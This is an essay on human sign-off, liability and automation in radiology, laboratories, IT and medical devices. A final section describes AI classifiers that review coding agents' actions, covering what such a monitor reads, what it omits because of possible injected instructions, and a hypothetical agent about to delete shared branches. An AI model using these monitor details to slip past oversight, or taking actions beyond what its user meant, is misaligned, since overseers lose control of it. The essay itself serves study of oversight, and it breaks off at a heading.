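In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. As 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* explains, participants answered one question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI. Figures from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* and AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* give these results for the brain bleed:

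| What participants learned | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and how often its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. In the cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided against the radiologist when AI had flagged the abnormality, and 63.5% did so when AI had also missed it.

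Error rates matter because a flag can be much weaker evidence than it appears. Where bleeds are rare, most flags can be false alarms, just as most refusals can be mistakes at a gate that sees few faults. A juror who hears only that the computer found the bleed may think the computer is much more reliable than it is. Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI gets everything right.

#### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

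*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a 2026 experiment by the same research group, tested whether the order of work affects how people judge a radiologist's mistake. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without AI and then with the result. Among participants told of a single read, 106 of 142 (about 75%) sided against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) among those told of two reads.

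The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 33). Reading the scan first therefore seems to help the radiologist's defence, though by how much is uncertain. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-read result was close to the earlier result without AI.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single read may look like passive deference to the machine. This doesn't fit the scenario well, because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. A simpler explanation is that participants saw the first, independent reading as evidence of care. Both explanations are guesses, because the study didn't examine participants' reasons.

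#### Does agreeing with AI protect a doctor?

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues used a different case in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). A cancer patient suffered harm after a doctor either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The study repeated an American experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), and added German doctors and members of the German public. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves, so doctors' opinions matter more there.

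Sorting the average ratings of the 1,202 Americans by the dose that the doctor gave separates the effect of the treatment from the effect of agreeing with AI:

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, agreement with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points. The 248 German doctors also rated rejecting AI advice that matched standard care as less reasonable (5.31) than accepting it (6.03). The effects are modest, and even the lowest American rating was on the reasonable side of the scale. But together with Bernstein's results, they suggest that a doctor who expects to be sued has a reason to agree with the AI.

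#### What these experiments can't show about real verdicts

Participants in the radiology studies read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, see how difficult the scan was to read, and discuss the case. They may also learn whether the hospital gave the radiologist enough time. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court, so the results may be more useful for understanding lawyers' fears than jury decisions.

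A radiologist's chance of losing a trial also differs from the share of individuals who side against them. Suppose a court picks 12 jurors at random from people like those in the 2026 study. If 75% of such people favour the patient, there is about a 95% chance that at least seven of the 12 do so before they discuss the case. If 53% favour the patient, the chance is about 47%. A 22-point difference in individual opinion therefore becomes a 48-point difference in the chance that a jury starts with a majority for the patient. Discussion could then widen the difference or remove it.

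Every participant also knew that the patient had been harmed, so the experiments can't show how people would judge the same way of working after a good result. They don't show whether double reads catch more bleeds either, because the researchers wrote the radiologist's mistake into both versions.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb blame, which protects the system. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

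**Many people share control.** In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks.

**The person closest to the accident has limited control.** Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At very steep angles the stall warning stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot began to correct this. The pilots still had enough information to recover, as Elish accepts, but the design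 made that information harder to use. Decades of research also show that people are bad at taking over suddenly after watching for a long time.

**Explanations of failures focus on the human operator.** Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident mainly on "human error", meaning errors by the operators rather than the designers. Certification rules can have the same effect. If an autopilot counts as working correctly whenever it gives the pilot the required time to take over, then only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

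**Blame should roughly match control.** Elish concludes that the operator gets more blame than they deserve, while the design goes unexamined and may cause another accident. She accepts that it's reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society, but she objects to which humans get the blame.

The first two claims are well supported for complex systems, and few people would reject the fourth. The third is the most open to doubt, because people do not always blame the operator. Elish herself gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians. The press learned of the accidents long after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mostly after sudden,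 highly publicised accidents in which the operator seemed able to act.

#### Testing the argument against the cases

The Citigroup fines don't fit the pattern of blaming the nearest human. That was the trader, who made an obvious mistake and clicked through the warnings, but two regulators fined the firm. The regulators had two years to investigate, access to the software's records and power over the employer. Newspapers rarely have any of these the day after an accident.

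The lawyers and Abarca don't fit either, because they had a lot of control. A signer who could easily have checked a citation is not absorbing someone else's blame. Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, so he was more like the managers whom Elish wants investigators to examine than the operators she defends.

Flight 447 has become a harder example since Elish wrote about it. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court found them "solely and entirely responsible". That finding contradicts the early headlines blaming the pilots.

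The judgment shows that early blame need not decide what a court concludes later, but it doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about public blame rather than legal liability. The process also took almost 17 years, and a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. Both said they would appeal the conviction, and Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the public prosecutor at the first trial had also opposed convicting them. "Solely" may overstate the companies' responsibility, since the pilots' actions were part of the cause.

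Elish's argument fits one of her other examples much better. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver in the car was supposed to watch and take over if necessary. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision but failed to classify her correctly, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the car's built-in safety features while its own software was driving. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a video on her phone.

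Uber reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Looking at only the settlement or only the criminal case would give a misleading answer about who was held accountable. The driver deserved some blame if she was watching a video, but Uber had designed a job that required constant attention and gave her almost nothing to do.

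### What a formal analysis adds

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to describe precisely how much a human can affect an automated decision. They model the software as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. The human is the outside source. They call a question "real" if different answers can lead to different possible results, ignoring the option to stop the program altogether.

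This produces three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

| Arrangement | Real questions | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Accepts or rejects the one route offered |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Chooses from several finished routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one | Helps to shape the route as the software plans it |

In this scheme, an approver who can only accept or refuse is doing "trivial monitoring". The term fits the mathematics but is misleading about safety, because the scheme measures how far a person shapes the output, while a gate exists to block bad outputs. A Qualified Person who refuses a contaminated batch hasn't changed what the factory made, but may have saved lives. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a process can be a crucial safety role.

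The scheme is more useful for Elish's question about control, because it shows that a person can be the last to handle a decision without having influenced any of it. An investigator can then ask which questions the person had to answer in the software, and whether the answers could have changed anything.

Chiodo and colleagues combine this with five places where failures can start: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures. At Citigroup, the software used a price of −1, the workflow lacked a vital hard block, the interface hid 693 warnings, and the trader clicked "OK". A report that recorded only "human error" would have left out the other three failures.

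#### Is there a trade-off between explanation and responsibility?

The most ambitious claim in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* is that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If the software asks a person many questions, the record reveals more about how the software reached its result. But it is also harder to tell whether the person or the software caused a failure, because their contributions are entangled. A single approval at the end makes responsibility easier to assign but reveals little about how the software worked.

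It can be hard to tell which of a person's answers caused a failure, but good records can reduce this problem considerably. Suppose a person answered 20 yes-or-no questions, the software recorded them, and it always gives the same result for the same answers. An investigator can rerun it 20 times, changing one answer each time, to see which changes would have prevented the failure. This won't always settle the matter, because two answers may have caused harm only in combination, and there are more than a million possible sets of 20 answers. The person might also have answered later questions differently if an earlier answer had changed.

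Chiodo and colleagues suggest sharing legal liability when nobody can separate the causes of a harm. They point to a 2006 British case about workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. The House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had started the disease.

Making each defendant pay only its own share of the damages is fair to defendants but can be hard on victims. Suppose a patient is owed £100,000, and a court assigns 60% to a software supplier, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the pharmacist. If the supplier is bankrupt, the patient may get only £40,000 at most. Parliament changed the law for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in 2006 for much the same reason, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. For approved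 decisions, it would be better to make the approver's employer pay the victim in full and then let it recover a share from the supplier.

### Does a named signer have a reason to refuse?

Defenders of personal signatures can reply to Elish that the threat of blame is useful. When a manager pressures everyone in the room to launch on Friday, someone whose name will be on the approval has a reason to resist. If only the company is held accountable, each person can hope that somebody else will object.

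A simple model shows when this works. Let q be the chance, as the signer sees it, that an item is faulty. Let d be the chance that others trace a faulty approval to the signer, L the personal loss if they do, and R the personal cost of refusing, such as an angry manager. A signer who considers only these costs will refuse if

q × d × L > R.

Suppose L is £50,000 and R is £500. If approvals are anonymous and d is only 1%, the signer gains nothing by refusing, even when certain of a fault. If a named signature raises d to 20%, the signer has a motive to refuse whenever they think the chance of a fault is above 5%.

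But the motive helps only if the signer can tell good items from bad ones. Suppose 1% of items are faulty and they all look the same to the signer, so q is 1% for each. With a loss of £50,000, the signer approves everything, because 1% is below the 5% threshold. If the organisation raises the loss to £500,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the signer refuses everything. No penalty can make this signer refuse more of the faulty items without also refusing the sound ones. Elish's concern and her critics' reply are therefore compatible. A named signature can improve decisions when the signer has the evidence, time and power to refuse, but it creates a crumple zone when the signer lacks them.

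The real cases give the deterrence argument only modest support. Abarca played a major part in postponing TSB's move in 2017, when he already had personal responsibility under the Senior Managers Regime. This fits the argument, but the project was running late and he might have postponed it anyway. Lawyers have signed their filings for generations, and some still cite invented cases. Nobody knows how many others caught an invented citation because they were afraid to sign without checking.

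AI also changes how a signer who fears liability behaves. The mock-juror results suggest that the safest choice for a radiologist is often to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing are too severe, and that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary follow-up tests. In the model, overruling a flag raises L if the radiologist is wrong. Personal liability could therefore strengthen the automation bias that the radiologist was supposed to correct.

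An organisation can encourage useful refusals without increasing the penalty. It can reduce R by protecting people who refuse in good faith. EU law partly does this by preventing anyone else from releasing a batch without a Qualified Person's certificate. An organisation can also judge signers by whether they checked properly, not only by whether the result was bad. For example, a hospital could record the radiologist's opinion before showing them the AI's answer. If the two disagree and the radiologist is later proved wrong, the hospital will still have evidence that they examined the scan themselves.

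## Approving a rule once instead of every case

When a signer has 500 items to approve in a day, a bigger penalty won't help, but the organisation can ask someone to approve a rule that decides most of the items. In this rule-level approval, a named person approves the rule, the limits on where it applies and the monitoring that should reveal its mistakes. Cases within those limits go through without a signature, and the rest go to a person.

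A manager who spends ten seconds on each of 14,400 payments needs 40 hours and probably catches very little. In the same 40 hours, the manager could study past payments, choose sensible limits and test them. Hospital laboratories, IT departments and the US drug and device regulator all use some form of rule approval.

### Releasing laboratory results

In many laboratories, a specialist reads each blood result before the doctor sees it. With autoverification, software checks each result against a set of rules and releases it if it passes them all. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, set out how a laboratory should introduce this. The laboratory manager appoints a team, which starts with common automated tests and writes the rules. The software holds a result if the patient's age or sex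 is missing, the analyser reported a fault, the sample is damaged, the value is outside a set range, or it differs too much from the patient's last result. A value that requires urgent treatment always goes to a person, who tells the doctor at once.

The team then tests the rules with invented results, including absurd ones and values just below, at and just above each limit. Next, specialists and the software judge the same real results, and the team examines any that the software passed but the specialists did not. The manager reads the team's report and approves the system for use. After that, the team monitors it daily, tests it again whenever the rules or the analysers change and, at first, reviews it at least once a year. If the software releases results immediately, staff must be able to stop it at any time.

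Approving a rule once can satisfy ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, which requires results to be reviewed and authorised before release. According to the *ISO/IEC 15189:2022 Working Document* (2023), a checklist from the accreditation body PJLA, software may do the reviewing if the laboratory validates and approves the criteria beforehand, reviews them regularly and can suspend the system quickly. Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić note in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* that accredited laboratories must also assess the risk to patients.

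Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe a system for thyroid tests at a Beijing hospital. It compares each result with any from the same patient in the past 60 days. To decide how large a change is suspicious, the hospital used a standard formula:

largest ordinary change = √2 × 1.96 × √(a² + b²).

Here a is the variation from the analyser and b is the natural variation within one person. The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and the 1.96 means that chance alone would produce a change larger than the limit about 5% of the time. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, a was 7.1% and b was 21.2%, which gives a limit of about 62%. If a patient's level was 2.0 last month, a result of 3.0 passes this check and a result of 3.5 goes to a person.

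In a five-day trial, 4,540 of 5,913 samples (76.8%) passed all the rules. Senior technologists checked 151 of those and found no errors. The hospital later discovered that its limits for three hormones were too strict and loosened them. After that change, 77.8% of samples passed, and the median turnaround time fell from 122 minutes to 89.

But the clean sample of 151 came from the stricter rules. Gao and colleagues judged the looser rules by pass rate and speed, which both improve when a rule lets more results through, whether or not those results are right. A laboratory that loosens a limit should check a new sample of results, because approval of one version of a rule doesn't extend to later versions.

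Pass rates can also overstate the work saved. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay*, software verified 71.1% of tests but only 21% of tubes. One tube often supplies several tests, so a person may still have to review at least one result from most tubes.

### Standard changes in IT

IT departments call routine work that can skip a change board's meeting a "standard change". Suppose a team renews the security certificates on its websites every few months. At first, each renewal needs its own approval. After 40 renewals without trouble, the team writes down the exact steps, the websites they apply to, the hours when staff may carry them out, a test to run afterwards and a way to undo the change. The board approves this procedure once and assigns it an owner.

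From then on, an engineer opens a ticket from the approved template and starts work straight away. The ticket records who did what. If a renewal fails, the engineer undoes it and the owner decides whether to withdraw the template. If the job needs a step that isn't in the template, the engineer has to stop and ask for an ordinary approval.

People are tempted to use these templates for changes they don't cover. An engineer with permission to restart the payments server may install an upgrade during the restart to avoid waiting two weeks for the board. A script that can perform only the approved steps prevents this better than a warning in the procedure does.

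### Plans for changing AI medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to change the AI software in a medical device may have to submit a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review and approve a set of future changes in advance, instead of one at a time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely impact.

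Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and expects to retrain it each year for new scanners. Its plan for these updates might list the scanners it may add, require each new version to find at least as many bleeds in 2,000 test scans as the old one with no more false alarms, and assess the risk that the software gets worse on older scanners. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. A year later the company retrains the software, runs the tests, and releases the update if it passes. Software that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission.

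The FDA accepts the test before anyone has run it, so a loophole in the test matters more than it would if the agency reviewed each update. Suppose a version that is worse than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A company that trains and tests ten such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require any version that passes to pass again on unused scans.

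### Who answers for a case that nobody signed

When a laboratory automatically releases a wrong result, the manager who approved the rule has to explain why its limits were reasonable, how the team tested them and whether anyone was monitoring the rule. The hospital probably still compensates the patient, as it would if a technician had signed off on the result.

Approving a rule once often makes the right person accountable. A technician who signs hundreds of results a day has little control over what the screen shows and could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails. The manager who approved the rule chose the limits, had weeks to test them and can switch the system off.

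A rule can still end up with nobody accountable for it if the manager who approved it leaves and nobody takes it over. The approval should therefore name an owner, transfer responsibility to a successor when that person leaves the role, and expire after a set time unless someone renews it.

A badly chosen limit causes the same error in every case it affects until someone notices, whereas a tired technician misses occasional errors. The owner's monitoring therefore matters as much as the original approval.

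### The MASAI trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used a rule to determine which scans needed two readers. The trial is the best evidence so far on what happens when a rule removes a second person's check from most cases.

Under the rule described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans in the top group, 7.2% of the total, went to two radiologists, and other scans went to one. Scans the software failed to score got the usual two readings. For scans in the top three groups, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to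 reveal the marks only at the end of their reading.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading without AI, and later excluded 19 of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published the final results in *The Lancet* in January. Together with the earlier paper, they give these figures:

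| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

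An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the woman's last scheduled screening. The number of interval cancers is the main measure here because it shows how many cancers got past the gate.

The researchers tested whether the interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher with AI than without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI system met this criterion, though the top of the interval is close to the limit of 1.20. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI, but the percentage of time saved would be smaller if each reading took longer.

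The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of the subtypes with a worse outlook (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

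The rise in sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden for the two years of follow-up. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The next screening round should provide more evidence.

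#### What the trial can't separate

In the AI group, the software set how many radiologists read each scan, gave them a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The marks may have made up for the missing second reader, or the scores may have made radiologists more alert when it mattered. The researchers hoped for the second effect, since people who search for rare targets tend to answer "nothing there". A trial would need a third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the marks, to measure how much the marks contributed. A clinic that bought only the scoring software could not assume it would get the same results.

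A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports dropping the second check on most scans, but not the only remaining one. The software labelled 655 scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall all of those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 who were called back.

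### When to drop case-by-case approval

To approve a rule once instead of every case, an organisation must first be able to measure the rule's errors. A laboratory can give the same blood result to its software and to a specialist and compare their answers. But an employer that uses a rule to reject job applicants never learns how most of them would have performed, so it can't tell whether the rule is any good.

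The harm from an error should also be small or reversible. The earlier test for whether a gate is worth having, pcH > G, applies to a signature on each case inside the limits. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these results is wrong, a specialist would catch 30% of the errors, and each signature costs 25p of the specialist's time. If a wrong result does £500 of harm, each signature prevents an average of 15p of harm, which is less than it costs. If the harm is £50,000, the average rises to £15 and the signature is well worth having.

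New cases have to resemble the ones used to test the rule. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past scans from British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The incoming scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. MASAI showed a milder sign of the same problem. The makers had calibrated the software to put about a tenth of scans in the top group, but only 7.2% landed there. MASAI's leader, Kristina Lång, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method and that the bar to starting is "rather low", since they mainly need to connect the software to existing systems. Installation may be that easy, but each clinic should also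 check how its own scans score before it removes a reader.

The rule needs an owner who can change or suspend it. Someone also has to keep sampling the cases that pass, because reviewers who check only the cases the software holds back won't see the faults it lets through.

A person must still approve each decision where the law requires it, as California law does when health insurers refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A British lender must also offer applicants human review even if it approved its scoring rule carefully, because under the ICO's draft guidance, that approval doesn't usually count as human involvement in each decision.

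### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a company checks 300 randomly chosen cases that passed its rule and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n cases without an error, the limit is roughly 3 divided by n:

| Cases checked, no errors found | Error rate probably below | Errors this allows in 100,000 cases |
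|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 7,200 |
| 151 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The shop's 40 successful renewals are weak evidence, since up to 7% of renewals could still fail, but they are enough for a certificate that an engineer can restore in minutes. The Beijing hospital's 151 clean results suggest an error rate below about 2%. The system passed 43,224 samples in its first three months of routine use, so up to about 850 of those results could have been wrong. The real number may well be close to zero, but the hospital would have to check more results to know.

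These limits assume that the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only 60% of them, finding no errors in 300 cases puts the error rate below about 1.7% rather than 1%. Planting a few known errors in the sample would show how many the checker catches.

*AutoVerification Validation* calls for a laboratory to test at least 20 samples per instrument, including some outside the limits, after the medical director has set the criteria. If well chosen, these test cases can show that the software follows the rule, but not how often the rule itself is wrong, because they are invented rather than picked at random from ordinary work.

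Sampling also takes time to reveal a new fault. Suppose a laboratory releases 810 results a day and checks one in 30, or 27. If a failing sensor makes 5% of the results wrong, the checks have a 75% chance of catching the fault on the first day. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is under 3% a day, and the fault will go unnoticed for more than a month on average.

Sampling doesn't work for rare catastrophes. If one wrong approval could kill hundreds of people, an error rate "below 1%" isn't low enough. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, an organisation with 100,000 cases a year would have to check every case for three years without finding an error, which would save no work. The organisation needs protection that doesn't depend on knowing the error rate, such as a hard limit on how much any one action can do or a delay during which someone can reverse it.

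Keeping a human signature is another option, but only if regular planted faults show that the signers notice something so rare.

### The circumstances a rule leaves out

Critics of rule-level approval object that a rule treats different people alike. Pregnancy changes thyroid hormone levels, and some common drugs and supplements affect the results or the tests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but their rules didn't adjust for pregnancy or medication. A pregnant patient's result could therefore be within the limits and still need a specialist's attention. The objection is stronger for loans and benefits, where the unusual circumstance may be a bereavement or a disability.

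Defenders reply that the software can send unusual cases to people. Rimac and colleagues, for example, let laboratories exclude newborn babies or treat some hospital departments differently. In Beijing, ten rules flagged combinations of hormone levels that made little biological sense. In one week they held back 75 samples, 14 of them from infants and children, and an endocrinologist agreed that all 75 needed a closer look. These were only 1.3% of the week's 5,668 samples, so this kind of care adds little work.

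The reply works only for exceptions that appear in the data. If the request form has no box for pregnancy, the software can't hold back pregnant patients' results. People outside the system therefore need a way to pull a case out of it. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalled women were called back because of symptoms they had reported, not anything on the scan. A family doctor who gets a normal thyroid result for a patient who is plainly ill can phone the laboratory. A benefits claimant can do something similar only if the office says that software made the decision and gives a number to call.

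Without a rule, people may not get much individual attention either. The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim weren't considering anyone's circumstances. Suppose a caseworker has 100 applications a day, or just under five minutes for each. If a rule grants the 80 simplest ones, the caseworker has 24 minutes for each of the other 20, which is long enough to phone the applicant. Those applicants lose the extra time if the office responds by dismissing four out of five caseworkers.

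## AI systems as approvers

Approving a rule in advance works when someone can write down which cases are safe. Safe cases are hard to specify for coding agents, because the same command can be routine or disastrous depending on what the user wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI instead use a second AI model to judge risky actions as their coding agents propose them, so the user rarely has to click "Approve".

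### How auto mode and Auto-review work

Auto mode, part of Anthropic's Claude Code, lets some actions skip review, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The agent can read and search files because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands, contacting websites or changing files elsewhere, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

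Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work on the code. The agent finds some on the company's shared server and prepares a command to delete them. The classifier blocks the command because the deletion is permanent and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

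The classifier reads the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read the files and web pages that the agent has opened, because these may contain hostile instructions. The classifier is therefore less primed than a colleague who has heard the author's reasoning, but it also has less information. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic tried including the omitted text, and the classifier did worse. When Anthropic gave it only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

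After its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that the classifier's approval is never enough for some actions, including certain deletions of critical folders and any command the user has asked to be prompted about.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, OpenAI's system for reviewing requests from its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change only certain files and has no internet access. It can act freely there but needs approval for anything outside. A separate Codex agent assesses each request, considering factors such as what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do.

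In a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have received 720 approval prompts instead of 3.

OpenAI separates the main agent from the reviewer for much the same reason that a bank separates its maker and checker. The main agent is working to finish the task and may treat the gate as another obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether the action should go ahead.

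### Anthropic's test of people against software

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and small-team plans, so new interactive sessions generally start in it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind that decision.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also measured how auto mode handled the same commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

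| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier stopped 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone.

The testers did even worse on the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their usual rate they would have refused about 16, but they refused only 6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and auto mode, so the two checks were not fully independent.

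Stopping those six extra dangerous commands would take a person about 73 hours, or 12 hours each, if each of the 1,053 sessions had 50 prompts and the person spent five seconds on each prompt. Real sessions average far less than one clearly dangerous command each, so the actual time per command stopped would be much longer.

Testers also became less careful as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits the experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the drop.

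#### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so this rate is weak evidence of how often users catch harmful ones. Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in ordinary language, and users can judge better than anyone else whether a plan is what they wanted. But rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. A good plan also doesn't guarantee that every command the agent later runs will be safe.

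Many users had already reduced the number of prompts they saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had written very broad permissions for Codex. Without a classifier, these people would often have no approver at all.

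### How much the comparison proves

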